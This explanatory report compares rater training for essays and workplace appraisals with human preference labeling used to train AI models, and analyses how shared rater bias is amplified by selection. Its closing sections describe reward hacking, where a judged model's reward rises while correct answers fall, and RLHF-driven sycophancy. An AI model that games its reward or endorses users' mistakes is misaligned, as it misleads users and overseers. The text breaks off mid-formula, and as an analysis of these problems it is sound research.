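# What rater training for human work can and cannot teach about judging AI outputs

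## How essays, employees and AI outputs are rated

Rater training teaches people to judge work by a common standard. Testing agencies train the readers who score essays, and employers train the supervisors who appraise staff. More recently, AI companies have hired people to judge their models' outputs, and they use those judgments to train the models further. In all three settings, a rater is a person who scores or compares pieces of work, though AI companies usually say "labeler" or "annotator". Testing agencies and employers have trained raters for decades, and this report asks how much of what they learned applies to judging AI outputs.

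Human raters judge both test answers and AI outputs because some work has no answer key. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a handbook from the American agency that runs the GRE admissions test, covers answers that can't be marked simply right or wrong, so someone has to judge how much skill they show. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that training models on human judgments developed for a similar reason, to handle goals that are hard to specify but that people recognise when they see them met.

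### A test essay

The ACT, a US college admissions test, has an optional essay in which students argue for a position on an issue and relate it to at least one other perspective. A score's *construct* is the quality it should measure. For this essay, the construct is skill in written argument, not neat handwriting or agreement with the reader's politics.

A *rubric* sets out in writing what earns each score. ACT's rubric has four domains (ideas and analysis, development and support, organization, language use), and readers score each from 1 to 6. A 6 in ideas and analysis requires an argument that "critically engages with multiple perspectives on the given issue".

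Words like "critically" leave room for interpretation, so testing agencies pair the rubric with sample essays. Experts read each sample and agree on the score it should receive. This is its *target score*, which ETS calls a consensus score. If the target score is 4 and a trainee gives the sample a 5, the trainee is one point too generous.

*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes how readers at ETS learn to use these materials. They first study samples that have already been scored and go over the reasons for each score. Then they score new samples themselves, and a leader polls them and explains the experts' scores. Each reader then takes a test alone. Readers who fail may retrain and try once more, but a second failure keeps them off live scoring for that shift. Even those who pass must requalify at the start of every shift.

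On the ACT writing test, two trained readers each score an essay in four domains. Wood, Nam and Li (2026) explain how the scores are combined in *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report*. If the two scores in a domain differ by no more than one point, the student gets their sum, so a 3 and a 4 make 7 on a scale of 2 to 12. If they differ by more, as with a 2 and a 5, a third reader decides the score. The GRE used a different procedure, which Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*. Scoring software checked a single human score, and if there was a discrepancy, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores.

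Two human readers rarely give the same essay widely different scores. Across 5,128 essays, Wood and colleagues found that the two readers' scores for ideas and analysis matched 68.0% of the time and were one point apart 31.3% of the time. Only 0.6% of the essays would have needed a third reader for that score.

Those percentages measure *agreement*, or how often two readers give an essay the same score. The first reader gave about 71% of the essays a 3 or a 4, so two readers scoring at random, in the proportions these readers used, would still agree about 29% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

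*Accuracy* is closeness to the target score, or to an independently known answer where one exists. Two readers who both give a 4 to an essay with a target score of 2 agree perfectly, but both are inaccurate. McClellan makes this point, and ETS explains that comparing raters with each other cannot reveal an error they all share, because it produces no difference between their scores. Agencies therefore mix essays with known target scores into the ordinary queue, without identifying them, and check how readers score them. Scoring leaders also reread a sample of each reader's work.

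Three kinds of error have names of their own:

- *Severity* is a tendency to score everything lower, or higher, than other raters do. A severe reader gives 3s where colleagues give 4s, on strong and weak essays alike.
- *Halo* means letting an overall impression colour the scores on separate criteria. A reader charmed by lively prose marks up the organization too, although the paragraphs are in no clear order.
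- *Drift* is change in a rater's standards over time. An essay that earned a 4 in the first week would earn a 3 from the same reader in the fifth.

To catch drift in scoring, agencies mix old essays into a new batch and compare their new scores with the original ones. In a hypothetical example from ETS, a testing program investigates if the average score moves by more than a quarter of a point.

For most essays written online, ACT now starts with a scoring engine trained on tens of thousands of human-scored essays. People read the essays on which the engine has low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest as a check.

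### A supervisor's rating

Workplace appraisal is less standardized than essay scoring. Typically, one supervisor fills in a form once or twice a year, scoring an employee on headings such as reliability, teamwork and quality of work. The supervisor must judge months of conduct, much of it half remembered and some of it never observed. They also know the employee and may have reasons to be kind or unkind. Often there is no second rater and no set of sample employees with agreed scores, which makes severity and halo harder to detect than in essay scoring. Employers have tried to make ratings more consistent, notably through frame-of-reference training, which uses practice ratings and feedback to teach supervisors a common standard. The result can affect pay or promotion, but like an essay score, it applies to work already done.

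### A choice between two AI answers

The best-documented early example of the AI workflow is InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them on the project, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, all steps that would be familiar to an essay reader.

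The judgment itself has a different form in *preference annotation*, where a labeler compares answers instead of scoring each one on a fixed scale. Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread failed to rise, and the model generates two answers. A names the likely causes and how to test for each, while B is a general lecture on yeast. The labeler reads both and picks A. The label records only that A beat B, so two poor answers produce the same kind of label as two excellent ones. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers at a time and asked for a ranking, because a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36.

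The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the essay readers' 68.0%, because chance alone would produce 50% agreement when labelers choose between two options, leaving ties aside, and 29% agreement on the essays. Preference labels also have no equivalent of the target score unless someone supplies one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preference data as judgments rather than ground truth, and lists as one risk that a labeler rewards confidence in a wrong answer.

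The choices then go into training a *reward model*, a model that predicts raters' judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

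The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the reward model gives the first bread answer 2.0 and the second 1.0, the difference is 1. Since $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, the model predicts that labelers will choose the first answer about 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

Training compares such predictions with labelers' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. It is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the labeler picked A, and $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31, if the labeler picked B. In the second case, training makes a larger adjustment to the reward model, raising B's reward relative to A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the rewards come to reflect whatever distinguishes the answers labelers chose from those they did not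 choose.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 would predict the same 73%, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, whereas a 4 on an essay corresponds to a paragraph in a rubric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not as an absolute measure. The proxy is imperfect even for the labelers who supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time.

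In the last step, the reward model replaces the labelers. The language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model's outputs moved too far from those of the starting version, to avoid optimizing too hard for an imperfect score. The cycle can then repeat, with labelers comparing answers from the newly trained model. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time.

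One variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as replacing the explicit reward model with an implicit reward difference. The labelers' choices matter just as much in DPO, so Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, extends nearly all of his analysis of annotators to it. Developers now also combine preference training with other methods, including training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Some of the preference labels come from a language model used as a rater, called an *LLM judge*.

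### Scoring finished work and shaping the next output

ACT's scoring engine and OpenAI's reward model are much the same kind of software, fitted to human ratings so that it can stand in for the raters. They differ in how their scores are used. An essay score describes a finished piece of work, while a preference label helps decide what a model will produce next.

If a reader gives a fluent but empty essay one point too many, the student keeps an undeserved point and the essay does not change. If labelers make the same mistake about AI answers, the reward model can learn to overvalue fluency, and training can then produce more answers that are fluent but empty. Essay scores also influence later writing, since students and teachers learn what readers reward, but in the AI workflow ratings are collected in order to change the output.

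The two jobs differ in four ways that could matter for rater training, and each raises a question for the evidence:

1. Developers select and train outputs to score well with raters, or with a model of those raters. Does someone who judges ordinary work accurately stay accurate on work produced under that pressure?
2. ETS wants "a true consensus of content experts" behind every target score. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. What can training achieve where the construct itself is in dispute?
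3. McClellan takes it for granted that readers must know the subject they score. A labeler may face a proof, a diagnosis or a long computer program that he or she could not have written. Can training help people judge content that exceeds their own knowledge?
4. In McClellan's account one scoring leader looks after a team of six to ten readers, and the work is slow and expensive. AI developers need labels in very large numbers. How much of the training and checking survives at that scale?

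## Experiments on training people to rate human work

Workplace psychologists have run most of the experiments on rater training. They typically train some volunteers, show everyone the same videotapes of managers at work, and compare the ratings with scores that experts agreed on. Testing agencies train people to score essays in much the same way, but far fewer experiments involve essay readers, according to Raczynski (2014), whose dissertation compares two ways of training them.

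### Frame-of-reference training

Two supervisors can watch the same employee and disagree because they have different ideas of what good work looks like. *Frame-of-reference training* is meant to give raters a shared standard. The trainer defines each dimension of performance, describes strong and weak behaviour on it, and has raters practise and compare their scores with target scores.

Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, pooled four experiments that used the same procedure. The participants were 471 undergraduates at three US universities. At random, 302 of them received frame-of-reference training and 169 attended a control session. Both sessions lasted about 45 minutes. The training went as follows:

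1. The trainer told participants that they would rate people on separate dimensions, and read out the definition of each one and the descriptions attached to points on its scale. The dimensions were analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity.
2. The trainer described behaviour that would illustrate different levels of each dimension. Asking a subordinate for input, for example, is a sign of leadership.
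3. Participants watched a practice video of someone who did well on some dimensions and badly on others, so a single overall impression would have produced wrong scores.
4. They rated the person, put their ratings up on a whiteboard and discussed them.
5. The trainer revealed the target score for each dimension and explained the reasons for it.

Control participants saw the same rating form and heard the same definitions, but then watched a general video about assessing performance at work.

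Everyone then rated two 15-minute videos from an assessment centre, a set of exercises that employers use to judge candidates. In each video, a senior executive played a sales manager meeting a subordinate. Three graduate students, with an average of three years' experience as assessors, had set the target scores by rating each video alone and then meeting to agree on a score for every dimension. On a scale from 1 to 5, the weaker manager's targets were 2.7 on four dimensions and 3.5 on interpersonal sensitivity, while the stronger manager's were between 3.5 and 4.0.

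Trained and untrained participants rated the stronger manager about the same, but untrained participants scored the weaker manager higher on five of the six ratings (one for each of the five dimensions and one overall). Gorman and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps people recognise poor performance.

They also calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source:

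| Source of variation | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Which manager the participant was rating | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters differing over how far apart the two managers were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Differences between dimensions for the same manager | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Which university ran the session | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Unexplained | 25.9% | 39.3% |

More than half of the variation in the trained group's scores reflected a difference between the two performances, compared with a third in the control group. Trained participants also agreed more about the size of that difference. But there is no sign that the training reduced halo. The average correlation between scores on different dimensions was 0.42 in the trained group and 0.39 in the control group.

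Gorman and colleagues acknowledge two reasons for caution. There was only one strong and one weak manager, so participants may have responded to another difference between the two, such as age or looks. The control group never practised, so practice alone might explain the result.

An earlier dissertation, *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman, 2008), offers an explanation of why the training works. Gorman measured participants' schemas, meaning how they organised their knowledge of good and bad performance. Trained participants had schemas closer to an expert's, and participants with closer schemas gave more accurate ratings. On this account, raters learn to see performance as the experts do, which is useful if the experts judge it correctly.

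### How much accuracy improves

Researchers usually report the effect of training as *d*, the difference between the average accuracy of trained and untrained raters, divided by the standard deviation. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of 29 studies and found an average *d* of 0.83 for frame-of-reference training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated that analysis with more than four times as many studies. Their figure for accuracy was 0.50, as reported by Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*

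If accuracy follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.83 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters, while a *d* of 0.50 means about 69%. Roch and colleagues suggest that the two analyses differ because of their sample sizes, the number of effects they included and how they measured accuracy. The later figure is probably the better guide because it is based on many more studies.

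Measures of accuracy matter because a rater can do well on one and badly on another. *Distance accuracy* is the average gap between a rater's scores and the target scores. If the rater gives $r_i$ to a piece of work with a target of $t_i$, the distance over $n$ pieces is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i - t_i|$$

A perfect rater has a distance of 0. The formula ignores the direction of each miss. Raczynski gives the example of a rater who scores two essays one point too high and two others one point too low. If direction counted, the misses would cancel out and the rater would look perfectly accurate on average, even though every score was wrong.

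Borman's *differential accuracy* measures, for each dimension, how well a rater's scores correlate with the target scores across the people rated. Suppose three employees have target scores of 3, 4 and 5, and a severe supervisor gives them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, although every score is a point too low.

Roch and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training improved differential accuracy more than it improved most other measures. It was also especially effective at improving behavioural accuracy, which concerns what the rated person did. The result for differential accuracy is promising for preference annotation, because a labeler who is equally severe on both answers can still pick the better one.

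There is less evidence on the other approaches to training. Behavioural observation training teaches raters to watch closely and take notes. Woehr and Huffcutt found effects of 0.77 on rating accuracy and 0.49 on observation accuracy, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues point out that few researchers have studied it.

An employer could also try to improve ratings by using more raters. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues (2013) compared how assessors' training, their background and the size of the rating team affected the accuracy of ratings of presentations in a simulated selection procedure. Training made the most difference, but larger teams also helped in most conditions.

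### Practice, feedback and explanation

Frame-of-reference training combines an explanation of the standards with practice and feedback. Most experiments test these parts together, often against a control group that received none of them. Hauenstein and McCusker (2017) set out to separate the effects of each part in *Rater training*, and used a more demanding control group.

Repeated practice made people's ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice made them more accurate still. Explaining the standards increased agreement between raters but made them no more accurate than the control group, so measuring agreement alone would have made the explanation look successful.

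This result makes older experiments weaker evidence for explaining standards to raters, because their trained groups usually practised and their control groups often did not. But some kinds of practice may not help. In an experiment with 144 students, Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, found that training had to match the kind of judgment people would make.

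Half of her students rated managers on a seven-point quality scale, with examples of behaviour attached to the points. The other half counted how many times each manager did each of 24 specific things. Within each half, some students received 90 minutes of training in judging quality, some received 90 minutes of training in noticing and counting behaviour, and a control group did a role-play exercise instead. The results, as average distance from the target score, were these:

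| Task | Trained to judge quality | Trained to count | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating quality (seven-point scale) | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Counting behaviour (0 to 3 or more) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

On each task, the students trained on that task came closest to the target scores. Training in counting also helped somewhat with quality ratings, but training in judging quality did not help with counting.

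The students in that last group practised counting on two videos and heard the correct counts afterwards, but they did no better than untrained students. This result counts against a simple reading of Hauenstein and McCusker in which practice is what matters, though two videos may be too little practice. Pulakos's explanation is that the students had learned to sort managers into good and bad, and then remembered the category instead of the behaviour.

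Almost all of this research concerns scores on fixed scales, so a program that works there may need rebuilding for preference annotation.

### Why warnings about errors don't make ratings accurate

Before frame-of-reference training, psychologists tried *rater error training*, in which trainers describe patterns such as leniency and halo, often with graphs, and ask raters to avoid them. It reduces these patterns. Raczynski's review describes a 1978 experiment by Bernardin in which 80 students rated their college instructors. The more error training the students received, the fewer of these patterns appeared in their ratings.

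Researchers found problems with error training when they compared ratings with target scores. In another experiment that Raczynski describes, Bernardin and Pence (1980) assigned 72 students to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training. The error-training group showed the least leniency and halo but gave the least accurate ratings. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, also found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy.

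*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compared error training with accuracy training, using 108 participants. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Participants who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

For example, suppose an employee is excellent at planning, teamwork and communication, with a target score of 5 on each. A supervisor who gives 5, 5 and 5 is perfectly accurate, but the scores look like both halo and leniency errors. After a warning about those errors, the supervisor gives 5, 4 and 3 instead. These ratings look more discriminating but are less accurate.

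The statistics researchers used to measure these errors did not separate them from accurate ratings. For example, a common sign of halo is that a person's scores on different dimensions are close together, but this also happens when the person is equally good at everything. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, combined data from 10 studies with a total sample of 1,096. The average correlation between measures of error and measures of accuracy was 0.05, and the 90th percentile was only 0.11 after corrections. They advise against using error measures as a sign of accuracy.

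A more recent experiment seems more favorable to error training. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues gave students one of three programs, a combination of all three, or no training. Students in the combined program, which included error training, gave an employee's work the ratings closest to the experts' scores. But that group had only 15 students, and their program also covered performance dimensions, a common standard and observation, so the benefit may have come from those parts. Error training did reliably teach people about rating biases, since participants who had it scored higher on a quiz about them.

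### What changes when essay readers train

Experiments with essay readers often measure severity and self-consistency separately, whereas a single accuracy score combines them. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 readers of an English placement exam at UCLA, half of them experienced. The readers scored overlapping sets drawn from 60 essays before and after training.

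She analysed their scores with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates severity and essay quality together. In a simple version, the chance that reader $j$ gives an essay a score of $k$ instead of the score just below it depends on three numbers:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = B - C_j - F_k$$

Here $B$ is the quality of the essay, $C_j$ is the severity of the reader, and $F_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$. If one reader is 1 unit more severe than another, the odds of the higher score fall by a factor of about 2.7 on every essay. The model also predicts each reader's scores. A reader whose actual scores differ greatly from those predictions is inconsistent, severe on one essay and lenient on the next.

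Training made the readers more consistent with themselves, but they still differed in severity afterwards. Eckes (2005) cites three studies of language tests in which differences in severity also remained after training, and a fourth in which they persisted in groups of raters over three years.

Consistent severity is the easier problem, because a testing agency can estimate it and adjust the scores. But Raczynski warns that a severe reader will still score some essays correctly, and the adjustment will make those scores wrong.

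Davis (2014) asked experienced teachers to score recordings from a speaking test. Before they were trained or had seen the rubric, their severity and consistency were typical of working test raters. Davis suggests that the sample responses he supplied may have been enough for them to reach this level. Training then brought their scores closer to each other and to the reference scores, while further experience had little effect on their scoring patterns. Because the teachers had years of relevant practice, the result is little evidence of how people new to a subject would score.

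Raczynski's own experiment concerned the cost of training. He randomly assigned 66 readers of a Georgia writing test to train in a group or at their own pace. Both versions used the same rubric, sample essays and practice essays. Readers in the group version discussed the samples with a trainer, while those in the self-paced version worked alone and met the trainer individually twice. The 62 readers who finished then scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 in each of four domains.

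More than 99% of the raters' scores were within one point of the experts', so Raczynski counted only exact matches as accurate. He found the two training methods equally effective, although the group version took more time and money.

"Equally effective" may be too strong. Raczynski had calculated that an experiment of this size had a 66% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and only a 20% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. Accounting for the readers' division into small groups reduced the 66% to 35%. Group discussion might also do more for beginners than for these readers, who had all worked on at least one earlier scoring project, where they matched the experts' scores exactly about 65% of the time.

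Two earlier comparisons in Raczynski's review don't suggest that it does, though neither assigned readers at random. Wolfe and McVay (2010) found that readers who trained online at their own pace were more accurate than those who trained in a group. Knoch and colleagues (2007) studied 16 readers and found that both methods improved self-consistency. Self-paced training did more to reduce differences in severity, and group training did more to reduce halo.

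*Rater Training in Medical Education* (2020), a review, describes a similar comparison between short and long training, in which 44 surgeons took either an accelerated or an immersive course in rating surgical skill. The immersive group matched expert scores 88% of the time and the accelerated group 80%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few surgeons it could easily have been real.

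### Live examinations and lasting effects

Results are weaker in medical schools, where examiners watch students perform clinical tasks and score them on the spot. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, most of which used some form of frame-of-reference training to try to align examiners' standards. Some studies found modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others found almost no change or that examiners simply became stricter.

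When training helped, it seemed to help most with borderline performances. This loosely fits what Gorman and colleagues saw, since the weaker manager in their study had target scores near the middle of the scale. When a performance is obviously excellent, a trained rater has little room to do better than an untrained one.

Few experiments test how long the gains last. The most encouraging result comes from Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975), which Raczynski describes. Their trainees rated people in videotaped job interviews and discussed the errors a rater might make with each tape. Six months later, they made fewer errors than an untrained group. But the researchers only checked whether two versions of an interview received similar average ratings, which doesn't show that the ratings were accurate.

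In a 1980 study that Thampy and colleagues include, 18 examiners scored videos of neurological examinations and scored them again two months later. In between, some received no training, some half an hour and some about two and a half hours. Training did not significantly improve agreement between examiners.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues followed their participants for a month. Participants became better at recalling what had happened in a film each time they were tested, whichever training they had received. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have mistaken this improvement for a lasting benefit of training.

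Most laboratory experiments end within a day, so they provide little evidence about drift in raters' scoring over time. Testing agencies do not assume that training lasts, which is why ETS readers retake a test before every shift.

### What the experiments cannot show

In nearly all of these results, accuracy means closeness to what experts think. Sulsky and Balzer criticised this practice in 1988. According to Gorman and colleagues' summary, researchers construct target scores in different ways, experts sometimes disagree, and the scores may not measure what researchers mean by a "true" score.

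The experiments in this section illustrate the first point. Gorman and colleagues relied on three graduate students who talked until they agreed. Raczynski used four experts and required at least three of them to give the same score independently. Pulakos required eight out of ten to agree for her counting task. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, averaged the experts' ratings and called the averages true scores on the grounds that the experts agreed with each other. Their median agreement was 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

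High agreement between experts rules out careless or idiosyncratic scoring, but not a *shared bias*, an error that most raters make in the same direction. If experts all give too much credit for a confident manner, their target scores will contain that error. Trainees who learn to match those scores will then count as more accurate in the experiment, even though they have become more biased.

This objection applies to some target scores more than others. Pulakos's experts had scripts of the videos to study beforehand, so they could notice things that a student watching once would miss. In the counting task, the target was how many times a manager did something, which is close to a plain fact, whereas a leadership score can't be checked that way.

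Experimenters also choose clear cases. The researchers who selected the videos for Gorman's experiments wanted unambiguous examples of good and bad behaviour. Raczynski's experts scored about 175 essays, and he excluded any on which they split evenly between two scores. This is sensible for comparing two training methods, but it means the accuracy figures come from work whose quality experts could agree on.

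Many participants in these experiments were students rating strangers on tape, with no stake in the outcome. Pulakos is cautious about applying her results to real supervisors, who, she notes, must remember months of work and have relationships with the people they rate.

For AI outputs, the most important limitation may be that the work doesn't change in response to the ratings. A manager on videotape isn't trying to please the students who will watch the tape, and can't record a new version after seeing their scores. The same is true of a set of 50 essays that students finished before the readers' training began. If raters overrate confident language after training, the experiment shows how much that affects their scores for those tapes or essays, but not what would happen if someone used the scores to produce the next set.

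Seven findings from this research would be useful for training people to judge AI outputs, if they hold there:

1. Frame-of-reference training brings ratings closer to experts' target scores, by about half a standard deviation in the larger meta-analysis.
2. Practice with feedback makes raters more accurate, while explaining the standards may only make them agree more.
3. Warnings about halo and leniency change the pattern of scores without making them more accurate.
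4. Training works best when it matches the kind of judgment raters will make.
5. Training makes raters more consistent with themselves but leaves some more severe than others.
6. Training helps most with weak or borderline work.
7. Raters who train at their own pace do about as well as those who train in a group.

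## Formal analysis of what selection does to a rater's errors

When AI developers select outputs by their ratings, errors in the ratings affect which outputs they select. The effect depends on the kind of error, and much of it can be worked out with arithmetic.

The simplest way to select on ratings is *best-of-N*. A model generates N outputs for the same prompt, a rater or reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising N increases the *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly selection or training favors high-scoring outputs.

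### Severity, random error and shared bias

Suppose rater $j$ gives output $i$ the rating

$$x_{ij} = q_i + w\,b_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the output's quality. The shared bias is $w b_i$, where $b_i$ is the amount of some feature that raters overvalue, such as length or agreement with the user, and $w$ is the undeserved credit that every rater gives for each unit of it. The rater's severity is $s_j$, negative for a harsh rater and positive for a generous one. The random error, $e_{ij}$, varies from one rating to the next and averages zero.

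When one rater compares outputs A and B, severity cancels:

$$x_{Aj} - x_{Bj} = (q_A - q_B) + w(b_A - b_B) + (e_{Aj} - e_{Bj})$$

A rater who takes a point off every output doesn't change which of two outputs scores higher. The same holds for best-of-N if one rater scores the whole set. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't cause selection to pick a worse output. The differences in severity that remained after training in Cushing Weigle's study are therefore a smaller problem for preference annotation than for essay scores. They matter again if a developer pools absolute scores from different raters, because an output can then win by getting a generous rater.

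Random error doesn't cancel in a comparison, but it shrinks when developers average several ratings. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out the standard theory. A rating's reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in ratings that is not random error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test made $k$ times longer, and it works the same way for the average of $k$ interchangeable raters:

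$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If one rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has 0.8 and the average of sixteen has 0.94.

Few developers collect sixteen labels for each pair of outputs, but fitting a reward model to many pairs has a similar effect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added random error to 300,000 comparisons, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. The best quality they could reach by selecting outputs with the resulting reward models still rose with the number of labels, along a curve of much the same shape as with clean labels.

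Neither step removes the shared bias. In a comparison, $w(b_A - b_B)$ disappears only if the two outputs have equal amounts of the feature. Averaging leaves the bias at full size, because every rater has added the same amount. Classical test theory counts this bias as part of the "true score", the average a piece of work would get from endless ratings. Here that average is $q_i + w\,b_i$, so ratings can be perfectly reliable and still biased.

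Researchers have met the same problem when combining several reward models or LLM judges. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that averaging reward models made them harder to exploit but did not remove the errors they all made. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general point that as developers add reward models with a common bias, training converges on the behaviour that the biased average favours. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models jointly scored another model's answers to school maths problems. The panel gave a steadier reward than a single evaluator, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

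### A pile of essays and the best of sixteen outputs

An example with numbers shows how the errors interact. Let the bias weight $w$ be 0.5 and leave severity out, so that

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{biased feature} + \text{random error}$$

Quality, the biased feature and the random error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the ratings is $1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25$, so their standard deviation is 1.5.

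Suppose these raters score a fixed set of student essays. The correlation between rating and quality is $1/1.5$, or 0.67. If training or averaging removes all the random error, the essays themselves don't change, but the standard deviation of the ratings falls to $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12, and the correlation rises to 0.89.

Now suppose the same raters choose the best of 16 outputs from a model. With bell curves, the average quality of the winner is

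$$\text{expected maximum of } N \text{ draws} \times \text{correlation between rating and quality}$$

The expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77, so the original raters select outputs with an average quality of 1.18. Their ratings have a correlation of 0.33 with the biased feature, so the winners also average 0.59 on that feature. A typical winner has a rating of 2.65, of which 1.18 comes from quality, 0.29 from the biased feature and 1.18 from random error. Auction theorists call this overestimate the winner's curse, since the highest bidder has usually overvalued the prize.

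Removing the random error raises the winner's average quality from 1.18 to 1.58, but it also raises the biased feature from 0.59 to 0.79, an increase of about a third in each. Selection now acts only on what raters consistently reward, including the biased feature, which they shouldn't reward.

| Raters | Correlation of rating with quality | Correlation between two raters | Quality of the winner | Biased feature in the winner |
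|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| No random error | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Half the bias | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| No random error and half the bias | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 0.43 |

Greater consistency therefore strengthens the effect of a shared bias. Consistency is still worth having in this example because quality rises too. But if each unit of the biased feature did more than two units of damage, choosing by these ratings would be worse than choosing at random, and more consistent raters would make the result even worse.

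The third row shows that agreement between raters can be a misleading measure of training. Halving the bias improves the outputs and nearly halves the unwanted feature, but two raters agree slightly less, because their shared bias was one source of their agreement.

Frame-of-reference training should reduce random error, but it can lower $w$ only if the experts who set the target scores are less biased than the trainees.

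### From labelers' bias to the model's behaviour

The bell curves simplify the analysis, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved results about selection and training that don't need them. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so sycophantic. The formulas apply to any behaviour with a measure $g$ that can be computed for each answer. For sycophancy, $g$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it.

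Their Theorem 3 covers best-of-N:

$$\mathbb{E}_{N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

The left side is the change in how often the behaviour occurs, compared with the original model. $U$ is an answer's rank by reward, measured as the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. An answer at rank $U$ beats $N-1$ other random answers with probability $U^{N-1}$, which explains the exponent. In best-of-16, a middling answer is almost never selected. An answer at the 99th percentile is about 14 times as common among the selected answers as among the original model's answers.

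Suppose that 30% of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake, and that these answers have an average rank of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for all answers. The covariance between agreement and rank is $0.3 \times 0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.03$. Best-of-2 selection raises the share of agreeing answers by twice the covariance, or 0.06, from 30% to 36%.

Theorem 1 covers training. It assumes that the developer maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. With the usual penalty, the ideal result is to multiply the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, and then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. The change in behaviour is

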